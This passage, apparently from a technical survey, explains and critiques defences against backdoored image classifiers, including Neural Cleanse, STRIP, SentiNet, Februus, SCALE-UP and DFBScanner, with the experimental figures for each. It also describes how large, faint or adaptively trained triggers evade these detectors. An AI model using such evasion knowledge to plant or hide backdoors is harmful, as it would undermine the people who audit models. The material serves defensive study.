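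Without the penalty, the optimizer could replace the whole picture with an airplane. Raising a mask entry by 0.1 adds 0.1·λ to the objective wherever the pixel is, so the optimizer keeps only the pixels that lower the classification loss by more than the penalty they add. This tends to leave a few high entries and many near zero. Counting the changed pixels would measure size more directly, but a count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for the optimizer to follow.

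The weight λ controls how heavily the search penalizes the size of the patch. If λ is too low, the search returns a large patch that works on every picture, and if λ is too high, it returns a tiny one that works on hardly any. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to class t. They don't give the rule, but presumably λ rises while the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures, which forces the patch to shrink, and falls when the patch works on fewer. They found that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage.

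The 99% requirement slightly weakens the first observation, because the real triggers in three of the paper's four backdoored models succeed only about 97% of the time and so don't qualify as solutions to the search. In practice this did no harm, and every patch the search recovered was smaller than the real one.

The defender repeats the search for every class, so a ten-class network yields ten patches. Wang and colleagues ran the search on the training images, but they could also distinguish all their backdoored models from the clean ones using only half of the test images.

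### The outlier test

The defender then checks whether one patch is much smaller than the rest. Suppose the ten mask norms are 12, 50, 52, 54, 55, 56, 58, 60, 61 and 63. The test has four steps:

1. Find the median, which is 55.5.
2. Find each norm's distance from the median. These are 43.5, 5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5. Their median, the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 4.0.
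3. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to get 5.93. This factor makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve.
4. Divide each distance by 5.93. The result is the anomaly index. For the class with norm 12, it is 43.5 / 5.93 = 7.3.

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The class with norm 12 has an index far above 2, and no other class has an index as high as 1.3.

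A single outlier inflates the standard deviation but barely changes the MAD, so the standard deviation would work less well. Here the mean is 52.1 and the standard deviation is 13.9, so the class with norm 12 lies only 2.9 deviations below the mean. With ten values, no value can lie more than 3 deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

According to Wang and colleagues, an index above 2 means a more than 95% probability that the value is an outlier. This holds for one value, but the defender tests every class. If mask norms followed a bell curve, 2.3% of values would lie more than two deviations below the middle, so a clean network with 43 classes would have at least one such value 63% of the time. However, all of their clean networks had indices below 2. Mask norms probably don't follow a bell curve, since they can't fall below zero but can be very large, which leaves less room for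 small outliers.

The test fails when there are very few classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that with two classes the index is always 0.67. The median is halfway between the two norms, so each norm's distance from the median is half the gap between them, and so is the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, and the test never flags a two-class network.

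The method works little better with three classes, the number in Gu and colleagues' street-sign data. The smallest norm gets an index above 2 only if its gap to the middle norm is more than about three times the gap between the middle and the largest. If a clean network's three norms were drawn uniformly at random from some range, this would happen about one time in four.

### Six backdoored models

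Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method, putting a white square in the bottom-right corner and poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two were the face recognizers from the Trojaning Attack, for which Liu and colleagues had computed patches that excite a chosen neuron.

All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and in each the norm for the infected class was well below the norm for every other class. The table compares the real and recovered patches by the L1 norm of their masks. The last column measures the overlap between the two sets of neurons that react most to each patch, each set being the top 1% of the second-to-last layer. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 means the sets are identical.

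| Model | Classes | Real norm | Recovered norm | Recovered / real | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 0.81 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.58 |
| Public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% | 0.12 |

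In the four BadNets models, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the real one and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the color-image models many were no longer white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the stamp's exact shape and color, and that the penalty removes any pixel the backdoor does not need. In the public-figures model, the backdoor evidently needs less than a third of the 24×24 stamp.

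The recovered patches also worked slightly better than the real triggers, with success rates all above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the real ones. This is expected because the recovered patches were optimized on the finished network, while the attacker chose a white square before training.

In the two Trojan models, the search found the right class, but the recovered patch differed from the real trigger in position and appearance. Wang and colleagues write that it was at least ten times smaller than the real one. That is true for the square, but for the watermark the factor is about six. The attack trains the network to respond to a strongly excited neuron, and other patterns can probably excite it too.

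The test flagged only the infected class in four of the six models. It also flagged one clean class in the Trojan model with the square, and 23 in the YouTube model. Chance probably doesn't fully explain those 23. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 classes beyond the cutoff by chance, but the clean version of the same network had none there. Wang and colleagues regard these false alarms as useful warnings because the flagged classes are easier to reach than the rest.

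### Repairing the model

A defender can use the recovered patch to look for the neurons that carry the backdoor. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the patch changed their output. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% to zero. But to stop the attack in the traffic-sign network, they had to remove nearly 30% of the layer's neurons, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.1 points.

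The two results are consistent if the network stores the backdoor redundantly, so that a few neurons can carry it alone but many others carry it too. They suggest that the neurons sufficient to activate a backdoor can be a very different group from those that must be removed to disable it. The effect of removing neurons also depends on the layer. In the last convolutional layer, removing at most 8% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate to below 1% in all four BadNets models and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

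Pruning failed on the Trojan model with the square. Removing 30% of the neurons lowered the success rate of the recovered patch to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two patches excite largely different neurons (an overlap of 0.10), so pruning that targets the recovered patch has little effect on the real trigger.

The same neurons can also be used to filter out stamped pictures as they arrive. Wang and colleagues set a threshold on the neurons' average output that rejected 5% of clean pictures. At this threshold, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of stamped pictures in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

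Unlearning worked better. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data, put the recovered patch on a fifth of those pictures and kept the correct labels. For the traffic signs, this made a set of about 3,500 pictures, 700 of them with the patch. For the public figures, where data were scarce, they used all the training pictures. They trained the network for one pass over this set. The table gives the success rate of the real trigger and the clean accuracy, in percent. The column "clean pictures only" shows the results of the same training without the patch.

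| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean pictures only | Clean accuracy before | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| German traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 92.9 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Public figures | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Trojan, square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
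| Trojan, watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 78.8 |

Training on clean pictures barely weakened the BadNets backdoors, as in the earlier test on traffic signs. Adding the patch to the pictures helps because it activates the neurons that need to change. The Trojan backdoors nearly disappeared even without the patch. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Trojaning Attack retunes a few specific neurons, so small adjustments to those neurons disable the backdoor, whereas BadNets training changes all layers.

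Unlearning with the recovered patch worked nearly as well as unlearning with the real one, which brought the attack success rate to between 0% and 1.4%. Unlearning the patches of wrongly flagged classes lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%, so false alarms did little harm. The repair can reduce accuracy more on other networks, as it did for VGG-19 in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*.

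### Why a stamp fits every assumption

A BadNets-style stamp meets every condition that Neural Cleanse relies on. The stamping formula describes the stamp exactly, so the search can return the real trigger. By contrast, no mask and pattern can reproduce a trigger that warps the picture. The stamp also looks the same and sits in the same place in every picture, so one patch works for all of them.

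The stamp works whatever the true class is, so the defender can pool pictures from all classes in one search. Backdoors that work on only some source classes need a separate search for each pair of classes. Because the stamp is small, the target class has an unusually small mask norm. An all-to-one rule has only one target class, so the defender can use the other classes' norms as a baseline. Several target classes distort this comparison, and under an all-to-all rule the stamp doesn't send all pictures to any one class.

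The pattern inside the stamp matters less. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with squares of randomly colored pixels and detected the backdoor in all four models. On traffic signs, they also detected backdoors triggered by triangles and checkerboards.

### Large triggers

A larger stamp produces a larger recovered patch, and at some size its norm no longer stands out from those for the other labels. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in steps from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Above 14×14, or 19% of the image, the anomaly index fell below the cutoff. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces.

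Neural Cleanse attributes the differences to the number of classes. It argues that with more classes, it takes a larger patch to send every picture to a clean class, so an infected class stands out even with a fairly large trigger. The faces fit this explanation. The digits and the traffic signs have nearly the same limit despite having 10 and 43 classes, so the number of classes can't be the only factor. How much the classes differ in appearance probably matters too.

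Most stamps in the experiments described so far cover less than 10% of the picture, well within these limits. Large stamps are also easier for people to see.

### Deep networks and poor solutions

The second observation is about the smallest possible patch, but the defender has only the patch that the search returns. If the optimizer stops at a poor solution, an infected class can look clean.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with a white square on CIFAR-10 and a white triangle on German traffic signs. Each trigger covered 3.5% of the picture, well within the method's range. For each dataset, they trained one clean and one backdoored model of each of four network designs. The attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The table shows which models Neural Cleanse flagged.

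| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | only the backdoored model | both models |
| ResNet101 | 101 | neither | both models |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | neither | neither |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | neither | neither |

The method gave the right result for only one of the eight pairs. The deepest networks in the original tests had 16 layers, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method almost always fails on deeper, more complicated networks. As the networks got deeper, the recovered pattern looked less like the trigger and more like objects of the target class.

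This points to a failure of the search, because each of these backdoored models does have a small trigger. The real one covers only about 36 pixels and works on nearly every picture. A pattern that resembles the target class can also lead to that class, but it is usually larger. An optimizer that starts toward such a pattern may never find the corner square. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the more abstract features of deep networks make the search harder.

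The tests by Abad and colleagues suggest that depth is only part of the explanation. They ran Neural Cleanse on the CIFAR-10 attack they also used to test fine-pruning. The attack's green square covers 0.6% of the picture, far below the size limit.

| Network | Flagged as backdoored | Class identified |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | yes | correct |
| AlexNet | yes | correct |
| GoogLeNet | yes | wrong |
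| VGG-19 | no | none |

Here Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the deepest network and missed it in VGG-19, the reverse of what Qiu and colleagues found on the same dataset. Most layers were frozen in three of the four networks, and the images were enlarged to 128×128 pixels, so the two studies differ in more than the trigger. Each setting had one backdoored model, so some of the disagreement may also come from differences between training runs.

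The result for GoogLeNet counts as a detection if the defender only wants to reject bad models. It is much less useful for repair, since unlearning a patch for the wrong class would probably leave the real backdoor working.

### Clean classes that are easy to reach

A class without a backdoor can also happen to have a small patch that sends other images to it. In Qiu's tests, Neural Cleanse flagged two clean traffic-sign models, which means some class in each was much easier to reach than the others. Universal perturbations show that networks without a backdoor can have this weakness.

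Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, measured how often this happens in a much larger set of models. They trained the models on four datasets with several network designs and tuned the cutoff for each combination.

| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 22 | 231 seconds |
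| CIFAR-10 | 53% of 180 | 12 of 66 (18%) | 383 seconds |
| German traffic signs | 54% of 720 | 10 of 78 (13%) | 4,383 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 70% of 280 | 7 of 44 (16%) | more than 24 hours |

Outside MNIST, the detection rates are weak evidence of how well Neural Cleanse finds stamps. All the MNIST attacks were BadNets, but the other datasets include up to ten kinds of attack, many with triggers spread over the whole picture. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets and failed on the more complex attacks. The false alarms don't depend on the trigger. Outside MNIST, the method wrongly flagged about one clean model in six, even with a tuned cutoff. Someone who checks many models, most of them clean, would see more false alarms than backdoors.

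### Cost with many classes

The defender has to run one search per class, so the running time grows with the number of classes. For the YouTube faces, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, which adds up to 5.2 hours for 1,283 classes. For the larger Trojan models, a full analysis could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues shortened this by stopping early, since the first few steps of a search already give a rough patch and the rest mostly refine it. They ranked the classes by norm after each step and stopped once more than 50 of the 100 classes with the smallest norms stayed the same from one step to the next for ten steps. They then ran the full search only on those 100 classes and on another 100 chosen at random to show the normal range of norms. This took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The anomaly index was almost identical, at 3.92 compared with 3.91, and the number of false alarms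 fell from 23 to 9.

### Successors that search differently

DeepInspect, a 2019 detector, replaces the direct search with a conditional generative model, a network that learns to produce a candidate trigger for each class it is given.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) starts from neurons instead of classes. It varies the output of one neuron while keeping the others in its layer fixed, and records how the class scores change. It picks the ten neurons whose effect in raising a class's score looks most suspicious and searches for a patch that excites each one. If such a patch sends more than 88% of other clean pictures to the class, ABS reports a backdoor. This cutoff is absolute, so ABS avoids the comparison between classes that makes Neural Cleanse fail when there are only two.

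ABS assumes that one neuron or a small group carries the backdoor, and this is its weak point. Qiu and colleagues poisoned 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training data for two networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Even at 11%, where the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, ABS found no patch that passed the cutoff. Its scores at 11% and 1.5% were about the same as for clean models. Qiu and colleagues think that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many.

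The original ABS paper reported scores at or near 100% in tests that included poisoning rates of 1% and 9%, which conflicts with the results of Qiu and colleagues. They point out that the paper gives only one score for all the rates, and they suspect it is the best case. Their own explanation fits the redundancy that Wang and colleagues found when pruning, though Qiu and colleagues did not examine the neurons directly.

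### Detection in a millisecond

Yu and colleagues skip the search for a trigger altogether. Their detector, DFBScanner, reads only the weights of the network's last layer and needs no pictures. The last layer computes a class's score by multiplying the picture's features by the class's weights and adding a constant, the bias. For a stamped picture with features v and a probability p for the target class, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the target's weights is

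(p − 1) · v

Early in training p is close to 0, so each step adds a multiple of v to the target's weights and raises its bias. Stamped pictures have similar features, so their steps add up and can make the target class's weight vector longer, raise its mean or make it unusual in some other way. These changes depend on the network and the trigger, so Yu and colleagues define 62 measures of the last layer and select the most useful ones for each combination of network and dataset. The detector flags a model if its scores on these measures differ too much from the average for clean models.

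On the same models as in the table above, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoors and flagged 1% of the clean models, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a larger set that includes all the clean models, it flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. In a separate test of eight kinds of stamp, it detected 135 of 160 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 197 of 200 traffic-sign models. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 misses came from one small network. Yu and colleagues attribute its weak results to its several fully connected layers, which dilute the trace that the backdoor leaves in the last one.

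The millisecond figure excludes preparation time. Yu and colleagues first trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measures and cutoffs. They also tried the detector without this preparation, by looking for outliers in a batch of models of the same design. With three backdoored models in each batch, it found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This test may be closer to the situation of a website that hosts many models.

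DFBScanner identifies a suspect class but doesn't recover a patch, so the defender has no trigger to unlearn. It could replace the early-stopping step of Neural Cleanse and identify the class to search first. Yu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows how the detector works can often avoid it, with some loss in the model's accuracy and the attack's success rate.

### What survives the removal of a trigger

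Unlearning a recovered patch teaches the network to ignore that patch, and Wang and colleagues judged the repair by whether the real trigger still worked. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report that after a network has learned to ignore its known trigger, other changes to a picture can often still make the network assign it to the target class. They found the same after two other kinds of repair, which lowered the original triggers' success rate to between 7% and 21%, while the other changes still worked 63% to 87% of the time.

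This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it may seem. The researchers calculated each change for one particular picture, so none is a stamp that someone could print and reuse. Changes of this kind, which are ordinary adversarial examples, also fool networks without a backdoor. The main results include no matching test on clean networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor. The researchers argue, based on the network's internal signals, that the changes exploit the same weakness as the trigger.

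The Trojan models in *Neural Cleanse* provide independent evidence that quite different patches can activate the same backdoor. The search recovered a patch that was 9% of the real trigger's size and in a different place, but led to the same class. A defender can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, but a repair based on the recovered patch may not stop the real one. After pruning, the Trojan model resisted the recovered patch but not the real trigger.

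A defender can reduce this risk by running the search again after the repair and checking that the norm for the target class has risen to the level of the other classes. This would reveal another small patch that works on every picture, but not changes that vary from picture to picture.

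## Testing an input by disturbing it: STRIP

Trigger inversion needs the network's gradients, so someone who only pays for access to a model has to test each incoming picture instead. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), short for "strong intentional perturbation", blends the incoming picture with many others and examines the model's predictions for the blends. If the picture is ordinary, the predictions are varied and uncertain, because every blend looks different. The model keeps predicting the target class for blends of a stamped picture, because the stamp determines the prediction whatever else the picture shows.

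The user needs a small set of clean pictures and the model's full list of class probabilities for each query, but not the weights, the training data or correct labels for the clean pictures.

### A stamped 8 that always reads as a 7

Gao and colleagues first showed the effect on handwritten digits. They put a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of 50,000 training images and labeled those images 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for a network without the backdoor, and it classified 99.86% of stamped digits as 7.

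The STRIP paper blends a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's answers differ from blend to blend. When the same 8 carries the square trigger, the network answers 7 for all four blends. The paper repeats the test with three other digits, blending each with 1,000 randomly drawn digits. The network gives a range of answers for the clean versions and only 7s for the stamped versions.

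### From blends to one number

The full test has five steps:

1. Draw N pictures at random from the clean set.
2. Blend each one with a copy of the incoming picture by adding the two pixel by pixel, each with a fixed weight.
3. Run the N blends and the original through the model. The answer for the original is the ordinary prediction.
4. Compute the average entropy of the model's answers to the blends.
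5. If the average is at or below a cutoff, treat the incoming picture as stamped.

Entropy measures how uncertain a list of probabilities is. If pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n, the score of the incoming picture is

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ · log₂ pₙᵢ

With ten classes, a blend that the model classifies with certainty contributes 0 bits. A blend with probability 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine contributes 0.79 bits, and an even split between two classes contributes 1 bit. The maximum is log₂(10) = 3.32 bits, when all ten classes get 0.1. If the model is certain about 60 of 100 blends and evenly split between two classes on the other 40, H is 0.4.

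This formula doesn't quite match the idea behind the test, because it averages the model's uncertainty about each blend and ignores whether the answers differ between blends. If a model answered 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete confidence for four blends of a clean 8, the score would be 0 bits, the same as if it had answered 7 all four times. Averaging the four lists of probabilities before taking the entropy would give 2 bits for the varied answers and 0 for the constant ones. The published version works because a blend of two ordinary pictures usually leaves the model unsure, but it is less able to tell clean inputs from triggered ones when the model stays confident.

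### A cutoff without any stamped pictures

The user has no stamped pictures, so Gao and colleagues set the cutoff from clean ones. The user computes H for many clean pictures, finds the mean and standard deviation of the values, and assumes they follow a bell curve. The user then chooses a false rejection rate, the share of clean pictures they are willing to reject by mistake, and places the cutoff at the matching point of the curve.

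In one CIFAR-10 network, the clean values had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, which gives a cutoff of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues report 0.28. The false acceptance rate is the share of stamped pictures that score above the cutoff and are accepted. The user can't measure this rate without stamped pictures.

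The bell curve is only an approximation. In the digit network with the square trigger, the entropy of clean inputs had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero, which is impossible for an entropy. A user who wants a false rejection rate much lower than that gets a negative cutoff, and the test then never flags anything.

### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

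Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of data and trigger with 2,000 clean and 2,000 stamped pictures each, using 100 blends per picture. The table gives the results at a false rejection rate of 1%.

| Data | Trigger | Mean entropy, clean pictures (bits) | Cutoff | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3×3 square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | heart, as large as the picture | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
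| CIFAR-10 | small patch | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | large patch | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| German traffic signs | small patch | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

They report an average false acceptance rate of 0.46% and summarize these results as a rate below 1%. The square on digits is an exception, because the user has to reject 3% of clean digits to let through less than 1% of the stamped ones.

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the scores of clean and stamped pictures did not overlap. With the small patch on CIFAR-10, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest stamped score was below 0.00000001, so any cutoff between them would have sorted every tested picture correctly. Zero misses among 2,000 stamped pictures is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

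Surprisingly, STRIP did worst on the digits, the easiest dataset. This may be because the digit networks stayed confident about most blends even when the digit was clean. Entropy for clean digits averaged 0.2 bits, compared with about 1 bit on CIFAR-10, which left little room between clean and stamped scores. Failed attacks can't be the main reason, because the square failed on only 0.14% of stamped digits, while the test missed 1.85%.

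In another experiment, Gao and colleagues backdoored a much shallower CIFAR-10 network that was only 70% accurate on clean pictures. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the test missed 0.6% of stamped pictures, but most of the missed pictures no longer triggered the backdoor, so they would not have helped an attacker.

False alarms may be a bigger practical problem than misses. If one picture in 10,000 carries a stamp, a false rejection rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for each stamped picture. On CIFAR-10, a far lower cutoff would have avoided the false alarms without missing any stamped pictures, but a user who has never seen a stamped picture doesn't know how low the cutoff can go. The user could set it at the lowest score in the clean set, which produced no errors on the traffic signs.

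### Why the stamp survives the blend

Blending fades the stamp but leaves it in place. This matters for networks that respond to the stamp only in a particular position, such as the CIFAR-10 networks that stopped responding when it moved by two or three pixels.

A simplified classifier illustrates why fading has so little effect. Suppose it adds up evidence for each class linearly and each picture gets half the weight in the blend. In a picture of a frog, "frog" scores 8 points above "airplane" and "truck" scores 4 points below it. In a picture of a truck, "truck" scores 9 points above "airplane" and "frog" scores 3 points below it. In the blend, "frog" leads "airplane" by (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5 points and "truck" leads it by (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. If the other classes are far behind, the standard conversion to probabilities gives 48% each to frog and truck and 4% to airplane, with an entropy of 1.2 bits.

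Now suppose the frog picture carries a stamp worth 20 points for "airplane". The blend halves this to 10 points, which still puts "airplane" 7.5 points ahead of both rivals, so its probability is 99.9% and the entropy falls to about 0.01 bits. The blend also halves the evidence for the frog, and the other picture's own evidence usually supports a different class.

However, the stamp must be strong enough to change the label even after blending halves its effect. A stamp that adds 10 points would still change the label from frog to airplane on the original picture, but in a blend with a second frog it would add only 5, too few to overcome the frog label's lead of 8. Backdoors that succeed on nearly every picture probably have a large margin, because training keeps strengthening the link between stamp and label as long as that lowers the loss.

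A sticker that works on any picture saves the attacker from designing a new one each time, but it is also easier to detect. The model has to ignore everything else in the picture, which a model without a backdoor does not do. Gao and colleagues therefore treat a flagged picture as a sign that the model very likely has a backdoor. They concede that the test can miss triggers that work only on certain source classes, which this reasoning doesn't cover.

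### How many blends, and at what cost

More blends make the average steadier but take more time. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing the number of blends, N, until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much. For a 20-layer network on traffic signs, the standard deviation settled at around ten blends, and ten were enough to separate all stamped pictures from all clean ones.

Making ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.0, compared with 4.6 to classify one picture without the test. Gao and colleagues describe this as 1.32 times the original time. They seem to assume that the model classifies the incoming picture in parallel with the blends. If the two steps run one after the other, the total is about 10.8 milliseconds, or 2.3 times the original. A customer who pays per query would pay for eleven queries instead of one.

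### Large triggers and faint ones

Neural Cleanse searches for a class that an unusually small patch can make the classifier predict, so it misses a large enough trigger. The STRIP score doesn't use the trigger's size. The test only requires the trigger to control the classifier's prediction, and a large trigger does that at least as well as a small one.

The heart on the digits was as large as the picture, and Gao and colleagues also laid a Hello Kitty image over whole CIFAR-10 pictures at 70% transparency (a mask value of 0.3 in the stamping formula). The attack succeeded 99.98% of the time. The clean and stamped scores still did not overlap, but the lowest clean score, 0.0035, was only slightly above the highest stamped score, 0.0024. A user who didn't know the highest stamped score could not be confident of choosing a cutoff between the two.

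When the small CIFAR-10 patch was 90% transparent, and so almost invisible, STRIP missed 0.1% of stamped pictures at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. It missed none at transparencies from 50% to 80%.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the test can train a model to give clean and stamped pictures similar entropy, but they argue that the entropy scores of the clean pictures would then reveal the attack. In their experiment, these scores no longer followed a bell curve and were always above 3.0 bits, compared with a mean of 1.11 for the same trigger without the adaptation. Pure guessing would score 3.32, so a user would probably notice the high scores while setting the cutoff.

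### Cutting out the region that matters

Other tests look for the stamp inside the picture. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM, the heat-map method that located the black square in Abad's networks, to find the region that most influences the prediction. It then subtracts areas that also support other plausible classes, which removes a face, for example, but leaves the patch. Finally, it pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many change to the class predicted for the original picture.

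A large piece of an ordinary picture can also change the model's answers by covering the objects underneath. To allow for this, SentiNet also pastes random noise with the same outline onto the clean pictures and records the model's confidence. A stamp changes most answers, but noise of the same shape leaves the model confident. SentiNet fits a curve to the two measurements for clean inputs and flags any picture whose measurements fall too far outside it.

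On the face recognizer with the square trigger from the Trojaning Attack, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 stamped faces that fooled the network (99.2%) and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean ones. It did worse on the BadNets stop-sign detector, where it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 13% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the detector's coarser heat maps, which include areas around the sticker.

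SentiNet is far too slow for a moving car. It takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, two of them to divide the picture into segments. Gao and colleagues also argue that it should struggle with large triggers, because a large pasted region hides the clean picture. Chou and colleagues' own results suggest that it can handle fairly large ones. In their tests, SentiNet caught 98.5% of adversarial patches that covered about a quarter of the picture and fooled a network without a backdoor. Because it also catches these patches, a SentiNet alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

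Neither STRIP nor SentiNet identifies what a flagged picture really shows. In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) also find the influential region with Grad-CAM, but they replace it with a gray box and use an image generator to fill in the box from its surroundings. The model then classifies the repaired picture. They train the generator on unlabeled clean pictures with gray boxes of random size and position.

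Februus treats every picture this way, stamped or not, so it needs no cutoff for flagging suspicious ones. The user does have to decide how much of the heat map to remove. Doan and colleagues choose the largest region whose removal lowers accuracy on held-out pictures by less than two percentage points. Without the repair step, removing the region can lower accuracy by up to ten points.

On CIFAR-10, with an 8×8 picture of a flower as the trigger, Februus lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25%. The model classified 90.1% of the repaired stamped pictures correctly, close to the 90.3% that a network without the backdoor scores on clean pictures. The process took 6 to 30 milliseconds per picture, depending on the network.

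How well the repair works depends on how much of the image the generator has to fill in. For traffic signs with a trigger that covered a quarter of the image, the attack success rate after repair was only 1.9%, but accuracy fell to 80.6%. STRIP would probably detect such a large trigger easily, but it would not return a label.

### Brightening the whole picture

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, disturb the picture without any other pictures. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and set anything above the maximum brightness to the maximum. The score is the share of the five brightened copies that keep the original label:

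score(x) = (number of factors n for which n·x gets the same label as x) / 5

The first factor raises a pixel of brightness 0.3 to 0.9, and the later factors turn it pure white. An ordinary photograph therefore loses most of its detail as the factor grows, and the model's label for it tends to change, while a stamped picture tends to keep the target label. The user needs the model's labels but not its probabilities or any clean pictures. Guo and colleagues measured only about 5% extra time, which is possible because the model can process the copies in one batch.

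They compared several tests on CIFAR-10 by AUROC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen stamped picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | BadNets stamp | Stamp meant to survive changes of place and look | Slight warp of the whole picture | Different faint pattern in each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
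| STRIP | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| ShrinkPad | 0.951 | 0.631 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| SCALE-UP, no clean pictures | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.918 | 0.945 |

Guo and colleagues, working outside Gao's group, also found that STRIP works very well on stamps (first column). The separation is slightly less than perfect, perhaps because they added noisy copies of the pictures to their test set. In the second column, where the backdoor tolerates movement, ShrinkPad works much less well because it relies on shifting the picture. STRIP leaves the stamp in place and does almost as well as before.

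STRIP is no better than chance on the last two attacks. Their triggers are faint and spread across the whole image, so overlaying a second image probably hides them, and the result looks like a blend of two clean images. SCALE-UP does much better on these attacks, but it is no better than STRIP on visible stamps.

Guo and colleagues also prove that brightened stamped pictures keep the target label, but only for a simplified model in which the number of poisoned pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Many attacks poison 1% or less. Their experiments are better support. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, where the attack worked less than 70% of the time, the AUROC was still above 0.95 for the stamped pictures that fooled the network and above 0.8 for all stamped pictures.

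The brightness limit can make SCALE-UP misjudge both stamped and clean pictures. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that a white square disappears when the area around it also turns white, so the stamped picture's label changes and it passes as clean. A clean picture made of pure black and pure white doesn't change when its pixel values are multiplied, so it keeps its label and looks stamped. The handwritten digits in MNIST are close to pure black and white, so SCALE-UP seems a poor choice for that dataset.

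### Tests that look inside the network

Hou and colleagues avoid the limit by scaling the model instead of the picture. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, each of which multiplies its signals by one learned number and adds another. They increase both numbers by 50% in the last such layer, then in the last two, and so on, and average the probability that the altered networks give to the label the original network predicted. In a backdoored ResNet-18, this probability hardly changed for stamped pictures and fell steadily for clean ones. In a network without a backdoor, it fell equally fast for both.

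They explain this with a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions about the signals, making the signals large enough pushes every picture toward the target class. Clean pictures therefore lose their original label, while stamped pictures keep the target label they already have.

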